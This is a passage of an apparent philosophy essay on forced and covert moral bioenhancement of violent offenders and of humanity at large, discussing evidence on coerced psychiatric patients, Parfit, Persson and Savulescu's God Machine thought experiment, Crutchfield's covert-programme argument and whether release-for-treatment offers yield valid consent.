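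Some of the patients who approved had never really objected. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* found that nearly a third of involuntary patients in Norway said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. Patients who refused and then changed their minds matter most for the "Thank you" test. *Coercion in psychiatric care* describes an American study in which about half of the patients who had at first denied needing hospital later revised their view. Someone who forces treatment on a patient like that and expects later approval would be right about half the time.

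All these questions were about admission, and patients can agree that they needed a hospital without welcoming everything that happened there. McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, reanalysed data from ten of the countries. Three months after admission, 57.7% of patients whom staff had medicated by force approved of being admitted, compared with 64.6% of the rest. The difference remained after they adjusted for diagnosis, symptoms and country. Seclusion and physical restraint were not clearly linked to disapproval. The gap is small, and forced medication may not have caused it, but it is a reason to be cautious about expecting people to be especially grateful for a forced change to their minds.

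Patients' reasons are more informative than their scores. Katsakou found that those who thought their admission was wrong believed less coercive help would have been enough, and saw the admission as a lasting threat to their independence. Ambivalent patients accepted that they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have worked. They resemble the victim of Chwang's prankster, who was glad of the result and still had a complaint. In a Swedish study that *Coercion in psychiatric care* cites, 51% of committed patients said their care had violated them as a person.

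Some of the best evidence for later gratitude comes from people with anorexia. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a 2026 review, reports that many young patients come to appreciate forced treatment if they understand that it was meant to save their lives. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* describes adults with long illnesses who mostly viewed inpatient treatment negatively, though many later accepted that they had needed it, particularly to restore their nutrition. Starvation can distort thinking, so a patient may judge better once she has regained weight. Her approval therefore resembles that of the recovered Karl who no longer hears voices. This evidence doesn't show how a sane man would judge a procedure that replaced his character.

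### Who is doing the approving?

If the procedure changes Karl enough, the man who thanks the officials may not be the man they forced. Derek Parfit argued that what matters in a person's survival is how far their memories, intentions, beliefs and traits carry over to a later self. He called this psychological connectedness. It comes in degrees, so a person can partly survive a change, as someone with severe amnesia might.

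Parfit's example of a young Russian shows why this might matter for consent. The Russian, a nineteenth-century socialist, will inherit a large estate in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can cancel. He fears that age will corrupt his ideals, so he makes her promise never to cancel it, even if he later asks her to. In middle age he asks her to cancel it. She may reasonably feel that he can't release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man, whom she thinks of as gone.

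If she is right, a calm man with new values can't forgive the officials for what they did to the angry man, because that claim belongs to someone else. But Karl's procedure probably wouldn't break enough connections to make him a different person. He would still remember his childhood and his two victims, speak in the same way and recognise his family. His opinion of the procedure would be largely his own, though the change in his values would make it weaker evidence than it looks.

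Tesink applies Parfit's account to punishment. Most penal systems accept that nobody should be punished more than he deserves, which depends partly on his culpability, or how much he is to blame. Tesink argues that a person becomes less culpable for a past crime as he becomes less connected to the self who committed it. A neurointervention could weaken those connections suddenly. Because it would target the traits behind the crime, such as aggression or poor impulse control, a small change to the whole person might greatly reduce his culpability. If doctors changed a violent man early in a ten-year sentence, keeping him in prison for all ten years could punish him more than he now deserves.

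Some philosophers would reply that blame is fixed when a crime takes place, so someone who learns self-control at 40 is no less to blame for a robbery he committed at 20. Tesink answers that even if the blame is fixed, the prison would be punishing a man only weakly connected to the one who committed the crime. This answer saves only part of the argument, because if blame is fixed, it no longer matters that the treatment targeted traits behind the crime. The argument then depends on how much of the whole person has changed, and Karl may have changed too little to justify taking years off his sentence.

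The argument also implies that a man who planned a murder could arrange to have his personality altered afterwards and then claim that much of his punishment was undeserved. Few people would accept this, which suggests that ordinary ideas of blame depend more on whether someone is the same human being than on Parfit's connections. Tesink notes that punishment might also deter people less if they expected to care less about their treated selves.

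Her argument is still useful against a government that changes its position on whether the calm man is still Karl. It might treat the calm man's thanks as Karl's own consent, which assumes that Karl is still there, and then say that destroying his old self was no loss because that self was a criminal. Or it might claim to have made him a new man but keep him in prison for the old one's crimes. Parole boards wouldn't correct this, because they mostly consider whether prisoners are still dangerous, which Tesink points out is a separate question from blame.

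Officials could avoid the problem by treating Karl after his sentence. Tesink objects that this would delay rehabilitation and lose the chance to make prisons less violent. Those are real drawbacks, but they matter less for a man who doesn't want the treatment. If officials treated him during his sentence and his risk fell to 5%, a state that had imprisoned him only to protect others would have little reason to hold him.

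### Asking both versions of the patient

In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man whom Dutch doctors were treating for severe Parkinson's disease. Electrical stimulation through electrodes implanted deep in his brain helped him move, but it also made him manic. He felt content and saw nothing wrong with himself, although he behaved recklessly and ran up debts. Drugs didn't control the mania. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but he became too disabled to look after himself.

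The doctors could find no stimulation setting that left him both clear-headed and able to move. He could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-headed but severely disabled, or in a psychiatric hospital with it, manic but able to move. They asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent only then. He chose the stimulation and the psychiatric hospital, and they had him legally committed there.

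If the Dutch doctors had asked the man only while he was manic, they would have learned little from his contentment, because the current had produced it. They relied instead on the choice he made while his mind was clear. He had already lived in both conditions, and he chose to give up that clarity. His choice shows that a person may knowingly accept a great change to his own mind. It doesn't show that he valued mania for its own sake, because he was also choosing to be able to move. Karl has made the opposite choice, and doctors using the same method would give his refusal the same respect, unless they counted it against him that he hasn't lived in both conditions.

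The American philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that such inexperience is a deep problem for many important choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you could become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but that you can't understand what it's like until you are one. You can't work out by imagining it whether you would enjoy it, and the change would also give you new preferences. Your friends' enthusiasm doesn't show that you should join them, because becoming vampires may be what made them enthusiastic.

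Paul thinks having a first child is a real example. She suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become, without pretending to know whether they will like it. Karl can answer that question now, and his answer is no. A hundred cheerful men who had undergone the procedure would give him good evidence that he would be cheerful too, but they couldn't tell him whether he should want to become someone with their values.

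A temporary version of the procedure would help with this. Suppose a drug made Karl calm for a month and then wore off completely. Like the Dutch patient, he could then judge the change from memory, with his old values back. If he asked for more, officials would have his consent, which is much better than a prediction of gratitude, and they would no longer need to force him. If he still refused, they could no longer discount his refusal for lack of experience. Forcing the trial month on him would still need a justification, but officials could first offer him the trial.

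## Would people made harmless still be free, and may everyone be treated in secret?

Baccarini and Malatesti would force moral bioenhancement only on psychopaths, but the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued that everyone may need it. They think evolution fitted people's moral feelings to life in small groups, so most of us care mainly about those close to us and about the near future. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012), they warn that climate change and modern weapons have made such narrow concern dangerous. They most want to prevent "ultimate harm", such as an engineered disease that kills millions and leaves the survivors in misery.

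Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims of their original argument from 2008, which run roughly as follows.

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become more able to harm millions of people. Making people cleverer would speed this up.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do this, a huge population is bound to include some of them unless humanity becomes much more moral.
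4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore bad in one respect until effective moral enhancement exists and people use it.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that if safe and effective moral enhancement is developed, there will be strong reasons to make it compulsory. This also depends on the assumption that a voluntary programme would miss the people it is most important to treat, which is plausible because someone planning mass murder is unlikely to volunteer.

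Harris rejects the first claim. Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in minutes, and that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris replies that in 2009 a passenger on a flight to Detroit probably saved 290 people by jumping on a man who was trying to set off a bomb. This is a good counterexample, but the argument doesn't need the first claim. Even if saving lives were as easy as taking them, one person with a deadly virus might kill millions before anyone could respond.

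Harris also objects that moral enhancement would reduce malice without eliminating it, so it couldn't guarantee safety if a single killer is enough, and that it would do nothing about disasters caused by incompetence. But an imperfect programme could still be worth having. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause a catastrophe, and each of them has one chance in a thousand of ever succeeding. A world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 would-be killers, and at least one would almost certainly succeed. If the programme changed 99% of them, the chance of any of the remaining 80 succeeding would be about 8%.

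No existing drug could do anything like this. Savulescu and Persson themselves describe an experiment with the hormone oxytocin, which can make people more trusting. Participants who inhaled it were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own to save a larger group, while those who inhaled a placebo showed no clear difference. Giving everyone a drug like that might worsen conflicts between groups.

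### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson also imagine a computer, the God Machine, that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anybody noticing. It acts only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grossly immoral act such as murder, torture or rape. It changes the person's mind or makes them forget the idea. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft, because its inventors think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and needs a strong justification. Savulescu and Persson don't expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future, if ever.

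Harris thinks people under such control couldn't be virtuous, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must". In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that goodness is a choice only if people can also choose evil.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom. They could still cheat on their taxes and learn from doing so. The machine would restrict them more than the law does, since people can break laws. But Persson and Savulescu think the freedom to torture a child is worth almost nothing compared with the child's suffering. Harris says he would not want to sacrifice freedom for survival. People may be entitled to put freedom before survival in their own lives, but a murder victim hasn't made that choice.

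Persson and Savulescu also deny that virtue requires the power to do wrong. They adapt a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You think it over and decide rightly by yourself, so the mechanism never acts. You seem to deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, although you couldn't have decided otherwise. Similarly, they argue that people who choose to stay in a room stay freely, even if the door is locked and they don't know it.

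In reply, *Moral Blindness* (Harris 2016) gives examples of freedom that people lose without noticing. A government might secretly cancel someone's passport. The God Machine might replace the painkillers that a dying man has saved for his suicide with sugar pills, or erase Harris's knowledge of Italian while he sleeps. Harris thinks these people have lost something even if they never try to travel, take the pills or speak Italian. He also complains that Persson and Savulescu have changed their position. In 2008 they wanted moral enhancement to ensure that nobody caused a catastrophe, but now they speak of improving people's motives and admit that the God Machine isn't moral enhancement.

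Harris's examples show that an option can be valuable even if nobody uses it, but not that every option is valuable. The ability to commit murder is much harder to value than the ability to speak Italian. The examples also don't undermine Frankfurt's point about praise, since a man who stays in a room to comfort a friend can deserve credit even if the door is locked and he doesn't know it.

Robert Sparrow's objection in *Better living through chemistry* is harder to answer. Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are free only if nobody dominates them. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Whoever controlled the God Machine would have the same power over everyone, even if the machine never intervened. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review which acts the machine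 blocks. But they would also have the machine stop the assembly from ever permitting some acts, such as torturing innocent people. Whoever wrote that permanent list would have power that later voters could not take back.

### What would Karl lose?

People who say that Karl would no longer be free might mean that he couldn't do otherwise, that he wouldn't be acting for his own reasons, or that he would deserve no credit for behaving well. What he would lose depends on whether officials weakened his rage or blocked his attacks.

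| | The procedure weakens his rage | The God Machine blocks his attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Power to do otherwise | He can still attack people but is much less likely to | He can't carry out a serious attack |
| Acting for his own reasons | He still weighs reasons, but others have changed what moves him | He acts for his own reasons except when the machine intervenes |
| Credit for acting well | He deserves credit for restraining himself, though it may be easier | He deserves credit when he restrains himself, but not when the machine does it |

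**The power to do otherwise.** The procedure would leave Karl with a 5% risk of violence, so it wouldn't make violence impossible. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu argue that improving people's motives wouldn't make them less free. If people can be free even when prior causes determine their decisions, better motives only change which decisions those causes produce. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their decisions, no drug can fully determine them either. This argument doesn't settle Karl's case, because it would apply equally to a drug that made him cruel or obedient, and it doesn't address whether other people may choose his motives.

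*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* to distinguish freedom to act from freedom to choose. In the novel, doctors condition Alex, a violent young man, to feel sick whenever he begins to form a violent intention. He can still choose violence but can't carry it out. A different treatment might change his feelings so that he never chose violence. Karl's procedure is more like the second treatment.

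Whether such a change would make Karl's choices less his own depends partly on what he thinks of his rage. Frankfurt held that people act freely when they endorse the desires that move them, unlike an addict who hates his craving. Karl wants to stay angry, but if he hated his rage, weakening it could help him act as he wanted. Douglas makes a similar point in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, replying to Harris that people capable of behaving morally often fail to because of temptation. Pugh also describes views on which a desire isn't really a person's own if somebody else controlled how it was formed, even if the person is happy with it afterwards.

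The God Machine would interfere much less with Karl's reasons than the procedure would. At the steady rate assumed earlier, men like him commit about one serious attack every ten years, so the machine might have to change his mind only a few times in his life. The procedure would change how he felt every day. If Karl cared most about remaining himself, he might prefer the machine, even though it would read all his thoughts and do nothing about his misery.

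Suppose a stranger insults Karl, and Karl walks away. After the procedure, he would know that he had restrained himself. Under the God Machine, he couldn't tell whether he had done so or the machine had changed his mind, so he could never be sure he had anything to be proud of.

Harris has said that he is defending liberty, not praise. Pugh suggests explaining this through Aristotle, for whom a good life consists in acting well as well as having a good character. On this reading, people are fully responsible only if their choices affect what happens, and under the God Machine the stranger would be safe whatever Karl decided. Pugh points out that prison also takes away people's freedom to do wrong. If that condemns the machine, it seems to condemn locking Karl up too. Violence can also deprive its victims of health and friends, which they need for good lives.

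Karl's objection that the procedure takes away his freedom to do wrong is weak, because he would still be able to attack people. The objection applies more clearly to prison. His better complaint is that other people are deciding what he should want.

### Should a compulsory programme be secret?

The philosopher Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should also be covert, meaning that people wouldn't know they were receiving it. He assumes that it is safe and necessary to prevent ultimate harm. Because ultimate harm would injure or kill large numbers of people, he treats the programme as a public health measure and compares covert and open versions by the values that guide such measures. Austin-Eames (2023), in *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?*, examines most of these comparisons and doubts that the covert version is better.

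Crutchfield thinks secrecy would increase overall well-being, because people can't avoid a treatment they don't know about, and objectors wouldn't be distressed by knowing that officials were changing them. Austin-Eames answers that many people might be glad to know that they and their neighbours were becoming kinder, and that people could riot if they discovered a secret programme. He also compares such a programme with disguising covid vaccines as flu vaccines. About 3% of people in the UK refused a covid vaccine in summer 2021, and he doubts that reaching them would have justified the deception.

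The comparison with covid may understate Crutchfield's case, because would-be killers have a special reason to avoid moral bioenhancement. In the earlier example, if only 3% of the 8,000 would-be killers escaped treatment, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 21%. If half escaped, it would be about 98%. The risk therefore depends more on who refuses than on how many people do. However, under an open programme, officials would know who had refused and could watch those people more closely.

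Crutchfield argues that "dead people have no liberties", so whatever best prevents ultimate harm protects liberty too. An open programme would also have to fine, isolate or imprison people who refused. Austin-Eames accepts that a secret programme would avoid those penalties, but only by taking away the chance to refuse. In a 2021 book, Crutchfield adds that an intrusion is worse when people know about it. Austin-Eames replies that ignorance only makes them believe they are freer than they are. That seems right, since cancelling a man's passport restricts his travel just as much if he doesn't know about it.

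Crutchfield also thinks secrecy would do better on equality and fairness, because it could stop people from using money or connections to avoid treatment. But the people running the programme would know about it and could exempt themselves, which would create a worse inequality than the one it prevented.

Crutchfield concedes that an open programme would probably be better for transparency and social trust, but thinks these values have mattered less in moral and political philosophy. He also cites evidence that more transparency sometimes reduces trust in government, and that many people are content for officials to make decisions in private as long as they can look into them when they want to. Austin-Eames points out that nobody could look into a programme they had never heard of. A secret programme would also need so many staff that somebody would probably reveal it, and people might then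 suspect that ordinary vaccines had a hidden purpose.

### Would ignorance protect autonomy?

Crutchfield claims that secrecy would also be better for autonomy, which he thinks requires authentic values and independence from outside influence. He says that an open programme and a secret one would influence people equally, so neither would leave them more independent. But he thinks secrecy would make their new values more authentic, because people would more easily accept the values as their own if they didn't know where they came from.

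Alexander Zambrano objects that people who know about the programme could examine their new desires and reject them. Crutchfield, in *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, replies that a programme people could resist so easily wouldn't work, and so couldn't be justified. Crutchfield adds that knowing about an influence often doesn't help people resist it. For example, two identical grey squares look different against lighter and darker frames, even to someone who knows they are identical. Austin-Eames also doubts that people could simply discard their deepest desires, but he thinks openness protects autonomy in another way, because people can refuse a treatment only if they know about it.

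Zambrano also imagines an evil genius who secretly gives people immoral desires that they accept as their own. If accepting a desire makes it authentic, these desires are authentic. Crutchfield agrees that they are, and argues that all our mental states have outside causes, as when a display of watermelons in a shop makes a customer want one. Austin-Eames replies that this would make the results of brainwashing authentic as well. The watermelon is a poor comparison, because the customer can see it and decide she would rather have grapes.

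Zambrano also objects that treating everyone in secret isn't a proper public health measure. He would allow such measures to restrict liberty only if the harm is specific, officials can identify how it would happen, and direct evidence shows that it is imminent or would be without the measure. Crutchfield answers that these conditions would rule out tobacco taxes, fluoridated water and the quarantine of people with a mysterious new disease. The conditions are probably too strict for measures like these. But a tobacco tax is a small burden that everyone knows about and voters can repeal, and officials should need much better evidence to secretly alter everyone's motives than to impose such a tax.

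*Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, raises the question of where such a programme could begin if people are generally bad. The people running it would presumably share the faults they were meant to cure, and secrecy would keep courts, journalists and voters from restraining them. Crutchfield claims only that if a programme is compulsory, it should be secret. Someone who accepts that claim but finds the secrecy unacceptable can conclude that there should be no compulsory programme.

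### Everyone, or only the dangerous?

Judged by results alone, changing everyone to prevent a very small risk from each person can be surprisingly close to changing Karl, whose risk is 60%. So even if the state may do the first, it might not be obvious that it may do the second. The 8,000 would-be killers in the earlier example would cause eight catastrophes on average. If each killed 100 million people, there would be one death for every ten people alive. Changing ten people at random would then save about one life on average, while changing ten men like Karl would stop five or six of them from seriously hurting someone.

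But this doesn't support people who think Karl is liable because of his crimes. Almost everyone in a universal programme would have done nothing to become liable, so its defenders have to say that safety outweighs the rights of the people treated. If that is enough, changing Karl can be justified without appealing to what he did to his two victims.

The two proposals also compete. Persson and Savulescu want to treat everyone partly because nobody can tell in advance who will cause a catastrophe. If officials could identify those people, they wouldn't need to treat everybody else. Ordinary violence is also hard to predict, but treating everyone to make up for that would add far more harmless people than offenders. In the invented example of a violence test on 1,000 people, it would reach the 30 future offenders whom the test missed, along with 630 more harmless people.

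The universal programme is in one respect easier to defend as necessary than changing Karl, because officials can confine him humanely instead, and they can't confine all of humanity. They can, however, guard dangerous viruses and nuclear material, which restricts far fewer people and doesn't alter their minds.

A universal programme that everyone knew about would also expose the people who voted for it to its side effects. This safeguard matters because participants in the bullying survey were more willing to require the pill for somebody else's child than for their own. A programme for offenders or a secret programme would lack this safeguard.

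Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, reviewed 85 articles and urged philosophers to stop speculating about improving all of humanity and to study realistic treatments for particular groups. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, still found virtually no consensus on any aspect of the subject. Narrowing the debate seems sensible, since a treatment that hasn't been shown to work in a few hundred violent men is a poor candidate for use on everyone. But a narrower programme still needs justification, because it burdens only the people selected for it.

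Officials might treat only Karl and do it secretly, perhaps by putting a drug in his food. This would spare him from being held down by guards. But he has already refused, so they would be deceiving him as well as overriding him, much as the housemate did to Lucien. If the drug harmed him, he wouldn't know what to tell a doctor, and he couldn't ask a court to stop a treatment he didn't know he was getting.

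## Is a choice between prison and treatment real consent?

Officials who don't want to force or deceive Karl can offer to release him from prison if he agrees to the procedure. If he refuses, he stays. Suppose he dislikes the idea of becoming a calm man but signs because he would dislike years in a cell even more. Most objections to forced treatment no longer apply if his signature is valid consent, but if it isn't, the officials are still forcing him.

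*When is coercive methadone therapy justified?* (D'Hotman, Pugh and Douglas, 2018) reports that for about 40 years Australian judges have offered heroin users shorter sentences in return for treatment, which may include methadone. It cites a finding that for every 100 people enrolled in methadone programmes for a year, New South Wales had 57 fewer break-ins, 56 fewer vehicle thefts and 12 fewer robberies. It also cites studies in which people who entered these programmes under pressure did as well as volunteers. But a treatment can work well even if the patient's consent isn't valid. Most of the argument about consent has concerned castration.

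### The claim that the offer is coercive

Douglas, Bonte and colleagues (2013), in *Coercion, Incarceration, and Chemical Castration*, quote two American legal writers who opposed making castration a condition of probation. Vanderzyl (1994), in *Castration as an Alternative to Incarceration*, called offering castration instead of a long sentence "an inherently coercive practice rendering truly voluntary consent impossible". Green (1986), in *Depo-Provera, Castration, and the Probation of Rape Offenders*, argued that a convicted rapist has lost so much liberty that he can't choose freely and has to accept "an alternative he would not otherwise have chosen".

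The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture raised a similar worry about the Czech Republic, where surgeons castrated more than 50 sex offenders between 2001 and 2006. The committee warned that prisoners may "acquiesce rather than consent" because they see no other way to avoid indefinite confinement. The Czech and German governments published rebuttals. According to McMillan's *The kindest cut?* (2014), these cited evidence that the operation works.

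Having only bad options can't be enough to invalidate consent. A woman with a fatal illness may have to choose between a risky operation and death. She would never choose the operation if she were well, but surgeons rightly accept her consent.

Vanderzyl and Green could answer that nobody gave the woman her illness, whereas the state put the offender in prison. Pugh's *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer* develops this reply. It suggests that coercion may require one person to subject another's will to their own, which a disease can't do. This difference is real, but it isn't enough to make the offender's consent meaningless either. A court that lets a vandal choose between a fine and community service has created both options, and few people would think his choice meaningless.

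### What is the prisoner entitled to?

Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal makes the slave better off than on a normal day. But the owner is still coercing him, because the slave should never have faced a beating.

Partly to deal with such cases, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer compared how a person would be treated if he refused a proposal with how he is entitled to be treated. On his account, officials threaten Karl if they say they will violate his rights or fail in a duty to him unless he agrees. They coerce him if the threat also leaves him no reasonable choice but to agree. If refusing would leave him with everything he is entitled to, they have only made him an offer. Wertheimer and Miller (2014), in *There are (STILL) no coercive offers*, conclude that releasing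 an offender on condition of castration isn't coercive, assuming that the prison term he would otherwise serve is just.

Suppose Karl deserves ten years in prison for his two assaults. After he has served two years, officials offer to release him if he undergoes the procedure. In one version of the case, the judge gave him the ten years he deserves. In the other, the judge gave him twenty to make him more likely to accept the offer.

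| | Just sentence | Lengthened sentence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Years he deserves | 10 | 10 |
| Years he serves if he accepts | 2 | 2 |
| Years he serves if he refuses | 10 | 20 |
| Undeserved years if he refuses | 0 | 10 |
| Does coercion invalidate his consent? | No | Yes |

Karl might be sensible to accept in both versions, but that doesn't make his consent valid in both. Douglas, Bonte and colleagues compare an unjust prison term to a kidnapping. A kidnapper who offers to return a child for a ransom gives the parent a new option, and the parent may be wise to pay. But the kidnapper had no right to hold the child, so he gains no right to the money. Similarly, a state that imprisons Karl unjustly has no right to demand treatment in exchange for ten years of freedom he is already entitled to. The parent can at least demand the money back later, but Karl may never get his old character back.

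Perhaps Karl would have accepted treatment even if the judge had given him only ten years. In that case the extra years may have played no part in his decision. Officials could find out by cutting the sentence to ten years, telling him it will stay there, and asking him again.

It is often hard to tell whether a judge has lengthened a sentence to make an offender accept treatment. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, a paper about insurance, offers a partial test based on another of Nozick's examples. A teacher who tells lazy students that they will get bad grades is warning them, not threatening them, if a fixed scale requires those grades. By the same reasoning, a judge who must give Karl ten years isn't threatening him, but a judge who may give anything from eight years to twenty is threatening him if the judge picks twenty to make him sign.

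Legislators can also write the threat into the law. FindLaw describes an offender who had to choose, under Louisiana law, between surgical castration and extra years in prison. If his original sentence was already as long as he deserved, the extra years would punish him only for refusing surgery. His agreement would then be invalid unless the state was entitled to demand the surgery.

On Wertheimer's account, therefore, we can't judge whether Karl's consent is valid until we know whether the state may confine him. If he has served the ten years he deserves and officials still hold him because he is dangerous, the validity of his consent depends on whether the danger justifies holding him. That is harder to show for the Karl who has never hurt anyone, so the same bargain might be a threat to him but an offer to the Karl who has served his sentence. Prison conditions matter too. Douglas, Bonte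 and colleagues accept that their defence of such offers may fail where prisoners face rape or assault or can't get ordinary medical care. A state that runs such prisons should improve them rather than use the prospect of staying there to get prisoners to accept treatment.

Some philosophers think Wertheimer's account makes coercion too rare. David Zimmerman objected that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and even a just prison does that. On his view, an offer can be coercive if the person making it keeps the recipient out of a feasible situation that the recipient would strongly prefer. Karl would strongly prefer to be free without the procedure, though it is unclear whether that counts as feasible while he is dangerous. Zimmerman's view describes the pressure on Karl well. But a prisoner who takes a literacy course to earn early release is under the same kind of pressure,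 and it would be odd to say that the teacher needs a justification beyond his consent for teaching him to read.

### Vulnerability and exploitation

Consent can also fail when nobody makes a threat. *The various faces of vulnerability* (Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen, 2023) distinguishes vulnerability caused by living under other people's control from vulnerability caused by mental disorder or brain injury. Many prisoners have both. Karl understands his situation, so his problem is mainly that officials control almost everything in his life. The *Kaimowitz* judges had the same worry about John Doe.

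The European Court of Human Rights has doubted consent given under this kind of dependence. In *Juhnke v. Turkey*, a prisoner first resisted a gynaecological examination and then underwent it, and the government said that she had agreed. The judges could not be certain that her consent was free and informed, because a detainee under the authorities' complete control can't always be expected to go on resisting. Some lawyers have proposed a general presumption that prisoners can't voluntarily consent to medical procedures that the prison initiates.

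That presumption seems too broad. Juhnke gave in to people who wanted to examine her immediately. Karl, by contrast, could have months to decide, with a lawyer and an independent doctor, and officials could promise in writing that refusing would not affect his visits, his work or his cell. These measures would protect him from the staff's daily power over him, but not from the pressure created by the length of his sentence.

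Prisoners may find early release very hard to turn down, but an attractive offer doesn't invalidate consent merely because it is hard to resist. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* gives the example of someone who badly needs money for a mortgage and is offered a million pounds for a sofa. The owner can hardly say no, but the sale is valid because the buyer has not illegitimately controlled the decision.

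Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can make a bargain wrong even if the consent is valid. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for a dying child's surgery only if her mother has sex with him. Feinberg thought the mother could validly consent, because the millionaire did not cause her desperate situation, but few people would defend the millionaire. Unlike the millionaire, the state did cause Karl's situation, by putting him in prison. Pugh and Douglas suggest that this may matter only if imprisoning him violated his rights, which again depends on whether the sentence is just.

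Even if Karl's sentence is just, officials could exploit him by offering to release him if he tests a dangerous version of the procedure that no free person would accept. The original procedure is much less exploitative because it is safe and would make him happier. The philosopher Bomann-Larsen argues that some offers, whether or not they are coercive, wrong offenders because the state is in no position to make them. Pugh and Douglas note the objection that this argument needs a clearer explanation of which offers the state may make.

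### What people in forensic care think

Philosophers can't settle by reasoning alone how free such a choice feels. Haveman, Jin and van Dongen (2026), in *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, discussed the question with 16 people in Rotterdam: three ethicists, three people with a more legal background in ethics, four academics, four clinicians and two people with lived experience, called "experts by experience". Fifteen took part in two focus groups, and one expert by experience asked for a separate interview. They talked about using brain scans to predict reoffending and brain stimulation to reduce it.

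Participants doubted that patients in forensic psychiatry could choose freely, since these institutions often require them to comply with treatment. One practitioner said that staff must respect a patient's refusal to take part in research, but might then have to tell him that he can't leave until experts have assessed how dangerous he is. An expert by experience thought that people feared the technology being used against them more than they hoped it would help. Some participants asked why brain stimulation should be treated differently from compulsory medication if its effects are similar. They agreed that for now clinicians should offer brain stimulation only to volunteers, because the evidence is so limited.

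These discussions show that some people who work in the field share the philosophers' doubts, but they show little about how prisoners see such offers. Haveman and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and LinkedIn. Only two participants were experts by experience, which the researchers acknowledge is a particular weakness in a study of coercion. Douglas, Bonte and colleagues cite some evidence that offenders who agree to treatments meant to prevent crime don't feel coerced, but people who accept an offer may see it differently from those who refuse.

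### Would it help to withhold the offer?

Even if prisoners can't validly consent to treatment, that may not be a reason for the state to withhold the offer. Douglas and colleagues point out that without the offer, a prisoner's only option is to stay in prison. Consent matters largely because it protects people's control over their own lives, and it would be strange to protect Karl's control by taking away an alternative.

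They illustrate this with Jeremy, an imaginary man of 55 serving eight years for raping a child. He hates his sexual desires and can't stop thinking about them. He accepts chemical castration as part of a parole agreement and can then pursue other interests. The treatment gives him more control over his mind as well as an earlier release. Karl would also be released earlier, but he wants to stay angry, so the case for treating him is weaker, though the case for letting him choose is just as strong.

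An extra option can still make someone worse off. Before officials make the offer, nobody can blame Karl for staying dangerous. Afterwards, a parole board might treat his refusal as a sign that he doesn't want to change and keep him longer than it otherwise would have. The offer would then carry the same kind of threat as the lengthened sentence. Douglas and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a man who refuses serves no longer than he would have without the offer. A real parole board would need a rule requiring this, and someone outside the prison would have to check that the board followed it.

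According to Pugh and Douglas, Shaw objects that making such offers tells the public that every offender who receives one needs the treatment. She would not allow the treatment even for offenders who request it, because it could change how society regards offenders as a group. Her fear is reasonable, but her solution would keep men like Jeremy in prison, with desires they hate, to protect the reputation of other offenders.

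D'Hotman and colleagues defend offers of methadone even assuming that the offers are coercive and the consent is invalid. Like Douglas in his argument about injections, they deny that treating an offender always requires consent. If they are right, a flawed bargain with Karl might be permissible, but officials would have to justify it as they would justify force, and could not cite his signature in answer to his complaints.

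### A right to be offered treatment

Dore-Horgan (2022), in *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?*, argues on three grounds that offenders have a moral right to be offered a neurointervention when it is safe, affordable and part of the most effective way to rehabilitate them.

- **Damage from prison.** A court sentences people to lose their liberty, not to leave prison less able to cope than when they arrived. If a drug would help prevent that decline, the state should offer it.
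- **Hope.** Prisoners are entitled to a realistic chance of release and a decent life afterwards, without having to make an enormous effort. Dore-Horgan imagines Adam, who lashes out when provoked and has tried several behavioural programmes without success. He expects to fail again after his release unless he gets some other kind of help.
- **Injustice.** Childhood poverty can affect the development of the brain and of self-control. If the state's failures contributed to a crime in this way, it owes the offender some compensation, which could include treatment.

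The argument from hope is the most relevant to Karl, though he has refused the kinds of help that Adam tried. The European Court has held that even prisoners serving life must have some chance of release, but it has not recognised a legal right to neurointerventions. The other two arguments depend more on facts about the person. Prison may not have damaged Karl, and he may have had a comfortable childhood.

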